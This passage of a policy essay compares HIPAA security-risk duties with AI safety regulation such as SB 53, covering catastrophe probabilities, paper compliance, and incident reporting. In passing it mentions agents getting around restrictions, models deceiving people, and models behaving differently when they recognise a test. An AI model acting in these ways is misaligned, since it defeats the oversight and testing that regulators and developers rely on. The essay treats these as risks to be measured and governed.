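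Health care loses data often enough to count the losses, but an AI catastrophe may never happen. Suppose an AI law halves the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of getting through ten years without one is

0.99^10 ≈ 90% without the law and 0.995^10 ≈ 95% with it.

Someone who began by thinking it equally likely that the law worked this well or not at all should be only about 51% confident that it works this well after ten years without a catastrophe. For catastrophes, then, outcomes won't eventually show whether the duty works. They haven't shown it clearly even in health care, which has hundreds of large breaches a year.

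But the warning about paper compliance becomes stronger, because a developer that rates the risk of loss of control as "low" will probably look right for years, whether or not it actually assessed the risk. Regulators will need to measure more frequent events, such as agents getting around a restriction, and how long staff take to notice them. If every developer had to count these events in the same way, a regulator could at least see whether the number per test was falling, and could check a sample of the logs to make sure developers weren't just counting fewer of them.

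HIPAA's lesson about acting on findings applies less well to AI, because hospitals usually know how to fix the problems they find. Encryption protects the data on a stolen laptop, and an offsite backup preserves records after a flood. An AI developer may discover that its model deceives people and have no reliable way to stop it. Even if the developer has a fix, showing that it works is harder than checking that a laptop is encrypted, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. When a developer can't fix the problem or confirm the fix, the only sufficient response may be to delay releasing the model or stop using it. HIPAA offers little guidance on that decision, because a hospital with a serious security problem still has to treat its patients.

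OCR mostly investigates after a breach. That doesn't work as a model for AI, because a regulator can't wait for the kind of catastrophe the law is supposed to prevent. OCR's audits are a better precedent. An AI regulator could still adopt OCR's practice of asking for the risk analysis that existed before the incident, if it did so after near misses as well as disasters. But it would need to know about the near misses, and SB 53 defines reportable incidents too narrowly to ensure that.
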